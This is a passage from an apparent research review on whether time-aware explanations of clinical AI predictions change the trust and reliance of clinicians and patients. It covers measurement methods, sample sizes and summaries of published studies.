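weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a nurse first estimates a patient's risk at 30%, the model's estimate is 60%, and she then revises hers to 45%. The weight of advice is (45 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 0.5, so she moved halfway towards the model's estimate. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully.

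The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because it then divides by zero. It also gives extreme values when the two are close. If the nurse starts at 58%, gets advice of 60% and ends at 63%, the weight is 2.5, although she moved by only five points. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* limited all values to between 0 and 1. This removes the extremes, but it also hides people who moved away from the advice. A nurse who went from 30% to 24% after advice of 60% would have a weight of −0.2, which the limit would change to 0. It is safer to decide before the study to exclude cases where the first estimate is within, say, ten points of the advice, and to report how many were excluded.

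Averages can also mislead. If half of the doctors ignore the model and the other half copy it, the average weight is 0.5, although no doctor gave the model that weight.

In the four-display design, participants in the groups with history need to see the past readings before they make their first estimate. Otherwise a nurse who raised her estimate after seeing A's rise would appear to be following the model. But seeing the history early also changes the first estimate. She might start at 50% instead of 30%. If the model then advised 60%, moving halfway toward it would give a weight of advice of 0.5 from either starting point, but her estimate would change by five points instead of fifteen. Weights of advice are therefore easiest to compare between displays that contain the same readings, such as the list with history and the full display.

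Making a first estimate can reduce how much people rely on the model. In the dropout study, the longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to switch. Clinicians who see the model's estimate straight away might therefore follow it more than the experiment suggests. This effect applies to all the displays, so the comparison between them is still fair.

### How many people the study needs

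The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on how much ratings vary, measured by the standard deviation (SD). For a difference of 0.4 points on a 7-point trust scale, the usual targets are an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. In a two-sided test, these targets correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 on the normal curve, and the calculation uses the square of their sum, about 7.85.

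| Comparison | Calculation | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two displays, everyone rates both, SD of the differences 1.2 | 7.85 × 1.2² / 0.4² | 71 in total |
| Two displays, separate groups, SD of the ratings 1.3 | 2 × 7.85 × 1.3² / 0.4² | 166 per group, 332 in total |
| Interaction of 0.4 points, four separate groups, SD of the ratings 1.3 | 4 × 7.85 × 1.3² / 0.4² | 332 per group, 1,328 in total |

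The within-subjects study is much smaller because it compares each person with themselves, so it doesn't matter that some people give higher ratings than others. Its sample size depends on how strongly each person's ratings of the two displays are correlated. The two SDs in the table imply a correlation of about 0.57. If it were only 0.3, the study would need 117 people.

The interaction takes many people to estimate because it is a difference between two differences: how much splitting the attributions raises trust when the history is visible, minus how much it does so when the history is hidden. The estimate therefore carries the full uncertainty of all four averages. An interaction of 0.2 points, which is at least as plausible, would require four times as many people.

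Few research teams could recruit 1,328 clinicians. A more realistic study would ask about 70 clinicians to rate both the list with history and the full display, which would answer the most important question. Detecting the interaction would take about 142 clinicians if each rated all four displays, assuming that the ratings of any two displays are equally correlated. If each clinician rated only one display, a study of the two main displays and the empty-text control would need about 500 in total.

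Small studies can't show that temporal detail has no effect. With 12 people per group, as in the maths study, the chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 points would be about 12% at the SD assumed here. To conclude that two displays are equivalent, researchers have to set a margin in advance and show that the difference lies inside it. With a margin of 0.4 points and no true difference, they would need about 181 people per group. In the pension study, Shymanski and colleagues used a margin of 0.5 points with 63 people per group, and their result for satisfaction with the AI only just passed the equivalence test.

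### A checklist for published studies

If a study fails any of the first four points, readers can't attribute its result to temporal detail, however large the effect is. The other points affect how reliable the result is and what it applies to.

1. Everyone saw the same predictions from the same model for the same kinds of patients.
2. Both displays contained the same patient readings, or the study measured the effect of the readings separately.
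3. The static explanation covered the whole history in summed form, using the same method and baseline as the time-aware one.
4. The displays had the same format and a similar amount of text, or there was an empty-text control.
5. The researchers had checked that the model used the patient's history and that the explanation was faithful to the model.
6. The cases included rising, stable and falling courses.
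7. Some predictions were wrong, and the paper reports reliance on right and wrong predictions separately.
8. The researchers measured trust in the model or reliance on it, not just preference for the display, and chose the main measure in advance.
9. Any measure of reliance compares decisions before and after the advice.
10. If participants used several displays, the order varied and the paper reports the result for the first display alone.
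11. The participants resemble the intended users, and there is evidence that they read the explanations.
12. The sample was large enough: for a 0.4-point difference, roughly 70 people who each rate both displays, or 170 per group if each person rates one.
13. A claim that experts and novices differ rests on a direct test of that difference.
14. A claim that temporal detail makes no difference rests on an equivalence test or a narrow confidence interval.

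## What studies with clinicians found

No published experiment appears to have shown clinicians the same predictions with and without temporal detail while holding everything else constant. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) lists four earlier studies that tested different types of explanation on clinicians, none of which used patient data from more than one time point. Hardt and colleagues compared explanations that differ in how they treat the past, but their raters judged only whether test results were signs of deterioration. Xian and colleagues compared three displays that all included temporal detail, and did not measure trust. Schlegel and Seidl say that researchers studying counterfactuals over time have mostly worked on the algorithms and still need to find out whether clinicians can use the results.

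The nearest studies therefore have to stand in for the missing experiment.

### Three explanations of the same alert

Brown and colleagues recruited nurses, trainee doctors and senior doctors from two US health systems. Of the 62 who started the online survey, 39 finished it, taking 48 minutes on average. The study's model estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. It is an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward. The researchers trained it on 284,302 hospital admissions with 55 features each.

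Each participant worked through five cases. The researchers built the cases from real patients at the 95th percentile of risk, changing some of their readings to raise the risk further. For each case, participants learned that the model had flagged the patient, studied a table of 13 features over time, and ranked the five they thought best showed the danger. They then saw three explanations in random order. After each one, they could change their ranking, and they rated how far they agreed that the explanation had increased their trust in the model's predictions, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

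| Explanation | What it shows | Increased trust | Increased understanding of the model | Average changes to the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution (integrated gradients) | How much a reading at a given hour raised the risk, such as the oxygen concentration 25.8 hours after admission | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual | The patient's measurements as lines, with other lines that would have brought the risk below the threshold | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
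| Rule | Conditions that keep the risk high almost whatever else changes, such as lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Attributions scored best on every measure. Their average of 0.54 for trust is about halfway between "neutral" and "agree somewhat", so participants reported only a modest effect. These self-reports are also a weak measure, because participants never rated their trust in an alert that came without an explanation. The study therefore relies on people noticing a change in their own trust and reporting it accurately, and some may simply have agreed with a favourable statement.

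Clinicians rated attributions higher than the other two types of explanation, but the ratings of individual cases probably overstate how certain that lead is. In those ratings, the adjusted lead was 0.17 points over counterfactuals and 0.21 over rules, both statistically significant, each with a standard error of 0.06. When participants rated each type again in general at the end of the survey, the adjusted lead was 0.24 points over both, but the standard error was 0.13 and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). The case-by-case analysis accounts for some clinicians giving higher ratings than others, but apparently not for a clinician who consistently prefers one type of explanation. Five ratings from such a clinician provide less evidence than five independent ratings, so the standard error of 0.06 is probably too small.

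This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including time, because all three explanations include it. The attribution and the rule give the hours of single readings, and the counterfactual plots whole measurements as lines. If seeing how a measurement changed won clinicians over, the counterfactual might have been expected to do best, but it came second. However, it also requires imagining a different patient, which may have put clinicians off for reasons unrelated to time. None of the three explanations describes a change in words. An attribution for oxygen at 25.8 hours doesn't show whether the patient's need for oxygen had been rising, although the table of past values would.

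Everyone saw the history in that table before any explanation appeared, so the history itself can't account for differences between the explanations. The study had no static arm, but one would have been easy to add. The researchers could have summed each feature's scores over time to produce a plain list from the same calculation. With the same 39 clinicians and five cases, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.17 points between the two versions if the smaller standard error is right, or about 0.36 points if the larger one is.

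Two other survey results matter for anyone planning that experiment. Thirty of the 39 participants (77%) wanted to see only the few most important features and their scores, rather than every feature. Temporal detail could lengthen even a short list, since a feature that takes one line when summed may need several when split by hour. Doctors thought explanations were more important after using them than before, while nurses' opinions did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that explanations are less likely to alter what nurses do because nurses follow set protocols more often.

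All five cases were high-risk patients, and a doctor on the research team had confirmed that they looked high-risk. The participants saw no false alarms, and more trust in these alerts would have been reasonable. The study therefore can't show how the explanations affect trust in false alerts.

### A whole interface against a plain record

Zhu and colleagues tested AICare, the interface for dialysis patients and women at risk of preterm birth, with 16 clinicians at three hospital sites in China. The clinicians ranged from medical students to chief physicians, and thirteen worked in kidney medicine and three in obstetrics. Clinicians had rejected static risk scores during AICare's development, which is partly why the developers chose a model that uses the sequence of visits.

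Each participant assessed ten patients, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the patient's record. The summary had the same core information but no predictions or interactive charts. Nine participants used AICare first, and the other seven used the summary first.

| Measure | AICare | Record only | p-value | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own assessment (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.29 | 0.018 | 16 |
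| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 41.6 | 47.5 | 0.023 | 16 |
| Seconds per case | 118 | 113 | 0.774 | 12 |
| Correct assessments | 72.5% | 62.5% | 0.619 | 8 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | 5.18 | Not applicable | None | 16 |

Clinicians felt more confident and found the work easier, but it is unclear whether they also made better assessments. Accuracy was measured with eight clinicians at one hospital, who each assessed five patients per condition. They gave 29 correct answers out of 40 with AICare instead of 25, a gap of ten percentage points. The five senior clinicians went from 14 correct out of 25 to 20, while the three juniors went from 11 out of 15 to 9. These differences could easily be due to chance. The model itself classified eight of the ten patients correctly, so a clinician who copied it every time would have scored 80%, more than the average with AICare.

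The trust score has no baseline for comparison, because the summary contained no AI. It was highest at the regional hospital (5.54) and lowest in obstetrics (4.42), where the model was also less accurate (an AUROC of 0.74, against 0.90 in kidney medicine). Three obstetricians are too few to show whether clinicians noticed the difference in accuracy, though it would be encouraging if they had.

AICare's results are weak evidence about the effect of temporal detail because the interface added many features at once. Compared with the summary, it gave users a risk estimate, a chart of earlier estimates, line charts of past laboratory values, markers showing which values mattered, a ranked list of risk factors, advice written by a language model and a comparison with other patients. The risk estimate alone might have raised confidence, and the line charts might have reduced the workload even without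 a model.

The participants rated the usefulness of each main component from 0 to 100, but these ratings don't separate the components' effects. The risk chart scored 83, the list of risk factors 81, the written advice 78 and the comparison with other patients 77. With 16 raters and standard deviations from 12 to 25 points, these scores are practically the same.

In the interviews, participants praised different features that showed change over time. A nurse praised the chart of past risk estimates, calling the trend "far more valuable than a single score". Two doctors praised the patient's readings instead. A resident said that seeing haemoglobin drop helped her connect it with events such as bleeding. A more senior doctor said that clicking on a point in time brought up all the key values and that this "enhances trust", which comes closest to a claim about trust. Four participants, including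 the resident, complained that the chart became messy or overwhelming when it showed several measurements together.

Clinicians also reported losing trust when they could see the model's reasons. One chief physician distrusted the system when it prioritised cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, in a context where this contradicted conventional knowledge. Another objected that the written advice had flagged a digestive disease when the recorded value was zero. But a third doctor said it "opened up my thinking" when the model emphasised sodium and parathyroid hormone, where she would have looked at albumin and potassium.

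In screen recordings from 12 of the participants, the nine seniors hovered over points on the chart's risk curve 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for the three juniors. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as experts testing the AI's logic. But several participants found the chart hard to read, which could also explain the hovering.

The researchers could isolate one temporal element by keeping the whole interface but drawing all the markers on the chart at the same size for half of the patients. Clinicians would then see the same estimates, histories and advice in both conditions, and only the information about which past values mattered would differ. Someone should check the markers first, because AICare takes its importance scores from an attention mechanism, and raw attention weights mostly did worse than integrated gradients in Yeo and colleagues' tests. Zhu and colleagues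 defend the attributions by citing the model's accuracy, which doesn't show that the attributions are correct.

### Taking advice without reporting more trust

An older experiment, reported in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2023), showed the patient's history the same way in both conditions. Its model used the diagnoses from a patient's past hospital visits to predict those at the next visit. Both displays showed the visits as columns of dots, one for each diagnosis, and stated whether the model expected a heart attack. The second display also explained the prediction by colouring the diagnoses that had influenced it, marking absent diagnoses that would have changed it, and giving the reasons in a sentence.

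To include timing in the sentence, the method first scores each diagnosis by the visits in which it appears. The latest visit adds 0.5 to the score, the one before adds 0.25, and the value keeps halving for earlier visits. The method then generates many artificial patients similar to the real one, records the model's predictions for them, and fits a small decision tree to those predictions. If the tree requires a score above 0.375 for a blocked heart artery, the display shows that doctors diagnosed the condition "at least once in the last two visits".

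That wording is slightly looser than the rule because the method lowers the threshold to 0.25 to make the rule readable. A patient whose only such diagnosis came at the second-latest visit has a score of exactly 0.25, so the sentence fits that patient but the rule doesn't. The underlying trees matched the model fairly well, scoring up to 0.90 out of 1 on invented patients that had been held back, but the researchers didn't repeat the check on the sentences.

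The 41 participants came from an online panel and included 26 nurses and 11 doctors. Each estimated a patient's chance of a heart attack, saw the model's advice and revised the estimate. They did this for two patients, once with the explanation and once without it. The median weight of advice was significantly higher with the explanation (0.33) than without it (0.12; p = 0.003). However, stated trust, which the researchers measured by asking how reliable, predictable and efficient the system was, did not differ significantly. Participants also did not feel more confident in their revised estimates or say they were more likely to use the system when it included the explanation.

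Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, had reported the same pattern among 28 people, with medians of 0.31 and 0. Several identical participant comments appear in both papers, so the samples probably overlap and the results shouldn't count as two independent findings.

Panigutti and colleagues describe the higher weight of advice as a rise in "implicit" trust. By the definitions used here, it is a rise in reliance, and they detected no accompanying rise in trust. Reliance rose even though participants found the explanation cluttered, disliked the diagnosis codes and said it slowed them down. The researchers worry that participants followed advice more readily because of an explanation they didn't think was good.

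The measure has a weakness too, because the researchers ignored the direction of each person's change. The advice always amounted to 100%, so someone who moved from 60% up to 70% got the same weight, 0.25, as someone who moved from 60% down to 50%. Each median also rests on a single patient per person, and the advice was correct every time.

Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to showing that a time-aware explanation changes clinicians' behaviour when they can already see the history. But it compared that explanation only with no explanation, so a sentence that named the blocked artery without mentioning the visits might have worked just as well.

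One participant wanted to see the length of time between visits, to interpret the results more accurately. This would be useful information about the patient, since two heart problems a month apart mean something different from two that are ten years apart. However, this version of the model used only the order of the visits, not the time between them. Adding dates to the display could therefore have misled clinicians, who could reasonably have assumed that the model used the dates.

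### Charts, text and the size of the effect

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), a larger experiment, found that explanations raised both advice-taking and trust. In the experiment, 63 surgeons and physicians made presurgical decisions about blood products, once before and once after seeing advice from an AI system. The advice came alone, with a chart of Shapley values (SHAP is a popular method for calculating them), or with the chart and a written clinical interpretation. The average weight of advice, a measure of how much the clinicians followed it, was about 0.50 for the advice alone, 0.61 with the chart and 0.74 with the chart and text. Scores for trust and usability rose in the same order.

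This comparison did not involve changes over time, but it suggests how large a confounding effect could be. Adding text to a chart raised the weight of advice about as much as adding the chart to a bare result. If researchers compared a static bar chart with a time-aware display that also described the patient's course in a sentence or two, they might find a similar gain and credit it to the information about time when the sentences had produced it. The blood product study had no filler text as a control, so it is unclear whether clinicians responded to what the text said or to its presence.

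Among participants from surgical departments, trust scores rose clearly with each addition, but reliance, measured as weight of advice, went only from 0.48 to 0.50 to 0.58, which was not a significant change. This was the opposite of the heart attack study, where reliance rose without a matching rise in trust. The surgical subgroup was small, so a real effect on their decisions could have gone undetected. Still, measuring only trust in this subgroup, or only reliance in the heart attack study, would have suggested success, so studies of temporal detail need to measure both.

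### What clinicians say they trust

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The participants looked at a prototype that predicts up to eight hours ahead when a patient will set off the hospital's early warning system. It showed the last 24 hours of vital signs and the three main factors behind the prediction according to each of two explanation methods, which partly disagreed.

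The clinicians said that explanations would matter most at first, when they were deciding whether a new tool was useful, and that they would later judge it by its record. Eleven of the 14 said that their trust would depend on factors such as repeated use and consistent performance, and six valued accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because finding out what was wrong with the patient was the staff's job anyway. For the same reason, few of the clinicians minded that the two methods disagreed, as long as the alert was right.

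The alert was right in both of the cases they saw, and they might not stay tolerant after a run of false alarms with contradictory reasons. The idea that explanations matter less over time is also a forecast, since none of the participants had worked with an AI-driven tool of this kind. Eleven had used simpler decision aids, and three still charted observations on paper. If the forecast is correct, a one-hour experiment would measure the effect of temporal detail at its largest. Researchers would need to ask again after some weeks of use, when clinicians had seen how often the model was right.

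Ten of the 14 wanted the system to present "physiological trends, rather than standalone routine metrics". The nurse whom Rahman and colleagues quote in support said that a long hospital stay is a well-known risk and adds little as a reason, whereas physiological variables do add something. Her point was about which reasons to list, so at least some of the ten may have wanted vital signs included whether or not the system described how they had changed.

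A project on cerebral palsy in infants shows that clinicians may accept a temporal display without feature attributions. The developers in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) had assumed they would need SHAP or a similar method, and were surprised that clinicians didn't demand detailed explanations. The clinicians instead consulted a graph of the model's predictions for separate five-second windows. Like AICare's risk curve, the graph shows what the model predicted and when, but not which features were responsible. For one infant the model gave a risk of 76%, and the clinicians considered the prediction but concluded that the risk was low. The developers interpreted this behaviour as a sign that the graph had created trust, but nobody compared the display with one that lacked the graph.

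In the interviews, clinicians tended to trust explanations that agreed with what they already thought. Twelve of Rahman and colleagues' 14 participants mentioned this. A heart specialist in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* said of the top-ranked blood marker, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." AICare's critics objected to factors that didn't match their own views.

Temporal detail could therefore raise or lower trust, because it gives clinicians more statements to agree or disagree with. For patient A, a nurse would expect a high estimate to be explained by a statement like "breathlessness rose from 1 to 4 in three days". For patient B, she would probably find an entry of −2.4 for the earlier breathlessness absurd, as the chief physician found cystatin C, even though the entry describes the model correctly. An experiment could find that one time-aware display raises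 trust and another lowers it, with the same model and patients.

### What each study varied

| Study | Who took part | What varied | What the researchers measured | Was time isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 39 nurses and doctors in the US | Attribution, counterfactual or rule | Self-reported gains in trust and understanding, changes to a ranking | No, all three explanations included time |
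| Zhu and colleagues | 16 clinicians in China | The full AICare interface or the record alone | Confidence, workload, speed, accuracy, and trust in AICare only | No, temporal detail came with predictions, charts and written advice |
| Panigutti and colleagues | 41 healthcare workers, mostly nurses | Advice with or without an explanation, with the visit history always visible | Weight of advice, stated trust, confidence, intention to use | No, the alternative was no explanation |
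| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | 63 surgeons and physicians | Bare result, chart, or chart with clinical text | Weight of advice, trust, satisfaction, usability | No, the study varied charts and text |
| Rahman and colleagues | 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia | Two explanation methods, shown during interviews | Opinions | No, there was no experiment on trust |
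| Hardt and colleagues | One doctor and two medical students | Attribution method, including the baseline | Whether the chosen results were signs of deterioration | Partly, but nobody rated trust |

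## What studies with patients and the public found

Clinicians tended to trust explanations that agreed with their medical knowledge. Most patients know less medicine, but they know how they have felt over the past week, so an account of how their symptoms changed might affect them differently. No published experiment appears to have tested this by showing patients or the public the same prediction with and without such an account. The nearest evidence comes from studies of apps that describe a person's readings without predicting anything, experiments in which healthy people judge an invented case, and interviews with people who use health apps and devices.

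### Describing a course without a prediction

Many health apps show users how their readings have changed. The app in *Engagement and predictors of use of a smartphone app for migraine self‐management* prompts people every day to record whether they have had a headache, then charts their headache patterns and medication use. Harris, Chen and Zaki (2020), in *A Framework for Generating Summaries from Temporal Personal Health Data*, turn such records into sentences by filling in templates. For example, a user might read that their step count was high on most days of the past week. In a preliminary evaluation, users found the summaries useful and easy to understand.

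If an app showed one of these charts or sentences beside a risk estimate, a patient would probably take it as the reason for the estimate, although it describes only the patient.

Laypeople can understand a display of change over time if it is simple. In *Patient-centered visualization of multistage cancer treatment trajectories*, Lackner, Bill and colleagues (2026) showed 112 people one of three timelines of treatment for an aggressive blood cancer and asked each person ten questions about it. People answered 87% of the questions correctly with a simplified timeline, 82% with the original and 81% with an interactive version that revealed details step by step. The interactive version also took the longest, at 32 seconds per question compared with 26 for the simplified one. These differences are small for groups of about 37, although the paper reports the gain from simplifying as significant.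 Still, the result gives reason to doubt that the layered displays many clinicians ask for would also suit patients.

### Symptom checkers and prior knowledge

Experiments on explaining medical AI to the public began with symptom checkers, which are apps that ask about symptoms and suggest a cause. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence—Driven Symptom Checker*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) showed 750 healthy UK adults a three-minute video of a chatbot questioning someone with head pain. The chatbot diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head that is named after the temples.

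Each participant saw one of four versions, in which the chatbot listed the symptoms behind its diagnosis, showed that 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received that diagnosis, gave a counterfactual, or gave no explanation. For temporal arteritis, the counterfactual was that the chatbot would have suggested migraine without the scalp and jaw pain. Participants then answered questions about how much they trusted the explanation and how well they understood it.

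The type of explanation made no significant difference for migraine (p = 0.65) and at most a marginal one for temporal arteritis (p = 0.09). Woodcock and colleagues suggest that people have little need of an explanation for migraine because they already know about it, but need one more for an unfamiliar disease. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers didn't directly test whether explanations mattered more for one disease than for the other, or measure what participants already knew. The diseases also differed in how serious they seemed to participants, about 70% of whom considered migraine not very serious, compared with 10% for temporal arteritis. With about 94 people per version, the study could also easily have missed differences smaller than 0.4 standard deviations between two types of explanation.

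One of the explanations did describe a change over time, giving nausea and a headache that "came on slowly" as the reasons for diagnosing migraine. People had slightly more faith in the matching explanation for temporal arteritis, which didn't mention how the pain began (p = 0.053), but the disease and the symptoms also differed. Showing some participants the migraine explanation without "came on slowly" would have come close to testing whether describing the change affects trust.

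Of the 195 participants who left comments, 59 feared that the chatbot had missed a more serious disease. Explaining how symptoms changed over time may not relieve that fear. Telling patient A that breathlessness rose from 1 to 4 explains why the estimate is high, but it doesn't rule out the other illnesses A might be worried about.

A smaller study from the same period, *Exploring and Promoting Diagnostic Transparency and Explainability in Online Symptom Checkers* (2021), began with 25 interviews about what users wanted explained. The researchers then built a COVID-19 symptom checker with three types of explanation and tested it on 20 people in a laboratory. The explanations improved several aspects of the user experience, but this is evidence about whether people like explanations. The study also did not isolate the effect of explaining how symptoms change over time.

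### When a diagnosis changes

In two other early experiments, at Michigan Technological University, students played a patient with a stomach complaint who consulted a fictional AI system, MediBot, over six simulated weeks. MediBot first gave the most likely diagnosis, which turned out to be wrong, and eventually diagnosed coeliac disease. The students rated their trust and satisfaction after each week.

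In the first experiment, with 80 students, some saw a weekly chart of how likely each disease was, along with a written reason. These explanations helped most around the time the diagnosis changed. A tutorial at the start improved students' understanding of how MediBot worked but did not raise their satisfaction. In the second experiment, with 113 students, written reasons alone did no better than no explanation. Adding charts or examples of earlier cases raised satisfaction in the middle weeks, but made little difference at the start and none once MediBot had found the right disease.

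The results for trust were less consistent. In the first experiment, the effect of explanations on satisfaction varied significantly from week to week, but the effect on trust did not. In the second experiment, the effect on trust did vary.

These experiments show when an explanation helps, but they don't show whether it should describe change over time. Every group went through the same story of symptoms that eased and then got worse. The richer explanations also contained more material, and there was no length-matched control. A time-aware explanation can provide the most information just after a risk estimate changes, so a study of temporal detail that shows each patient's risk only once could miss the main benefit.

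### The same numbers as a chart or as text

Later experiments have used real prediction models. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) used QCancer, which estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and risk factors. They showed descriptions of fictional patients to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students.

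The researchers compared Shapley values with a simpler method called occlusion, which resets one feature at a time to its baseline and measures how much the estimate changes. For patient A, occlusion would attribute 10 percentage points to temperature, because a normal temperature would lower the estimated risk from 55% to 45%. Everybody saw charts of Shapley values. Half also saw occlusion results as a chart, and the other half saw occlusion results as text. The table gives the public's average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

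| Explanation | How well people felt they understood it | How much they would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley chart | 5.62 | 4.82 |
| Occlusion chart | 5.49 | 5.06 |
| Occlusion text | 6.55 | 5.41 |

The format of the explanation had its clearest effect on the public's sense of understanding. Changing the occlusion chart to text raised this by about one point, while changing the method and keeping the chart made almost no difference. Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often the critical factor. Trust did not differ significantly between the text and the occlusion chart among either the public or the medical students. The public trusted the text significantly more than the Shapley chart, while the medical students trusted the occlusion chart more than the Shapley chart.

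Researchers who compared a line chart over time with a static bar list could easily mistake a one-point difference caused by format alone for an effect of temporal detail.

People could also feel that they understood an explanation without knowing what its numbers meant. Most participants could name the most important feature. But their estimated chance of choosing the correct definition of the percentages from four options ranged from about 24% to 39%, depending on the group and the method, compared with 25% for guessing.

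The percentages are easy to misread as shares of a patient's risk. Joyce, a fictional patient, has an estimated risk of 31.9%, but her six occlusion entries add up to 108 points. Each entry correctly shows what would happen if that feature alone were normal, but occlusion lacks completeness, so the entries need not add up to her total risk.

Joyce's case also shows how a time-aware explanation could mislead. In her description, swallowing has become "increasingly difficult", but QCancer records only whether she has difficulty swallowing. It would therefore have been false to explain that her risk was high because the problem was getting worse, even though that would have sounded sensible to a patient or a doctor.

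*INSIGHTS* (2026) compared two methods of choosing examples to show how a time-series model behaves. Of the 103 participants, those who saw examples chosen by the new method identified the model's behaviour correctly 77% of the time, and the others did so 68% of the time (p = 0.08). The first group also found the explanation more complete and the task less demanding, but most of the other ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly. A better explanation of a time-series model may therefore do little to raise trust, although this study did not test a static explanation for comparison.

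Average ratings can also hide differences between users. Weitz, Zellner and André (2022, *What Do End-Users Really Want?*) surveyed people about three interactive explanations for an app that detects stress. One let users change inputs such as resting pulse, another showed the important features as circles of different sizes, and the third answered questions. People's preferences depended on their personality and demographics.

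### How much people trust medical AI to begin with

Patients may already have doubts about AI before they read any explanation. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,185 US adults in mid-2024 for *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*. Participants read about medical recommendations from a doctor alone, a doctor using a risk calculator, or a doctor using AI. They trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor using AI least. The odds of trusting a recommendation rather than distrusting it were 41% lower with AI than with a calculator.

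The researchers told participants beforehand that calculators can easily explain their predictions and that AI can't always do so. The gap could therefore come from the lack of an explanation, from the label "AI" or from both. No participant saw an explanation, so the survey can't show whether one would have closed the gap.

People's intentions differed less between AI and the calculator than their trust did. The odds of being likely rather than unlikely to follow the recommendation were only 16% lower with AI. A study that asked patients only about trust could overstate how much an explanation changes what they do.

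### Checking a system against one's own body

People who monitor their own health regularly compare the results with how they feel, which healthy people watching a video can't do with a diagnosis. For *Wearing Trust*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people aged 61 to 76 in China who had used health wearables for at least four months. One believed a poor sleep score only when they also felt tired. Another accepted a high reading after exercise, when they could feel their heart beating fast, but thought similar readings were exaggerated when they felt nothing.

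In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician said they would open an explanation only if the AI's risk estimate differed from their own impression of the patient.

People can usefully check a reading against how they feel, but someone who believes only readings that match their symptoms will dismiss a true warning about a problem that has no symptoms yet. Meng and colleagues also warn that bodily sensations can be delayed or misleading, so a reading that matches them may reinforce an error.

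One interview comes close to addressing temporal detail. A participant's previous device showed only a heart rate, which felt "empty", and the participant suspected that the numbers were made up. The new device showed curves and graphs divided by time. The participant couldn't explain what they meant but felt that the device "is analyzing a lot of things". This suggests that a temporal display can raise trust even when the user doesn't understand it. However, only one person compared the two devices, which were different products, and the graphs showed readings rather than reasons for a prediction.

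A description of how symptoms changed gives patients more to check. If the 1 in patient A's diary was a mistake, patient A is better able than a nurse who wasn't there to notice it in a time-aware explanation.

But A can check only the record in this way. A cannot tell from bodily sensations whether the model used the rise, or whether such a rise usually comes before a flare-up. If the rise happened, A might accept the whole explanation because the one part A can verify is true.

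Predictions may also affect how patients feel. Zhou, Karaturhan and colleagues (2026), in *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy*, interviewed 14 women who had used menstrual tracking apps, some of which predict moods and symptoms. Several said predictions affected how they felt. When a prediction didn't match their mood, most questioned themselves, and only two expressed doubts about the app's accuracy. One woman changed the dates of past periods so that the predictions would fit her mood better.

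Zhou and colleagues' interviews suggest that this problem is worse for moods than for physical symptoms. One woman said she had noticed pain without the app's help, but that the app had made her more aware of mental symptoms. Breathlessness may fall in between, because worry can make it feel worse. The effect can also occur without AI. Another participant had tracked her cycle with pen and paper and found that knowing where she was in it gave her an idea of how she "should" feel.

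For a symptom diary, this could create a feedback loop. If an app tells A that breathlessness is rising and a flare-up is likely, A might pay more attention to every breath and enter a 5, and the model would raise its estimate again. The app would then accurately report a further rise that its previous explanation had helped to cause. Asking for each day's entry before showing that day's estimate would reduce the problem, although A would still remember the previous day's warning.

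## Whether the added trust is deserved when the model is wrong

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice and is right in 75 of every 100 cases. With static explanations, users follow 80% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. With time-aware explanations, they trust it more and follow 88% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong. Since rejecting wrong yes-or-no advice gives the right answer, users are right in 75 cases with static explanations and 77 with time-aware ones.

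| Out of 100 cases | Static | Time-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 75) | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | 15 | 11 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 77 |

With the time-aware explanations, users follow 14 of the model's 25 errors instead of 10. They also become less selective, because the gap between how often they follow right and wrong advice shrinks from 40 percentage points to 32. A study that reported only overall accuracy would miss both changes and count the explanations as a success, since accuracy rises from 75% to 77%.

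The time-aware explanations lead users to follow right advice in six more cases and wrong advice in four more. If following wrong advice does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting right advice, patients are better off with the static explanations. The model's accuracy matters too. If users kept following right and wrong advice at the same rates, the time-aware explanations would raise users' accuracy only when the model was right more than two-thirds of the time. At a new hospital where it was right in 60% of cases, they would lower users' accuracy from 72% to about 70%.

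### A static summary and an interactive interface

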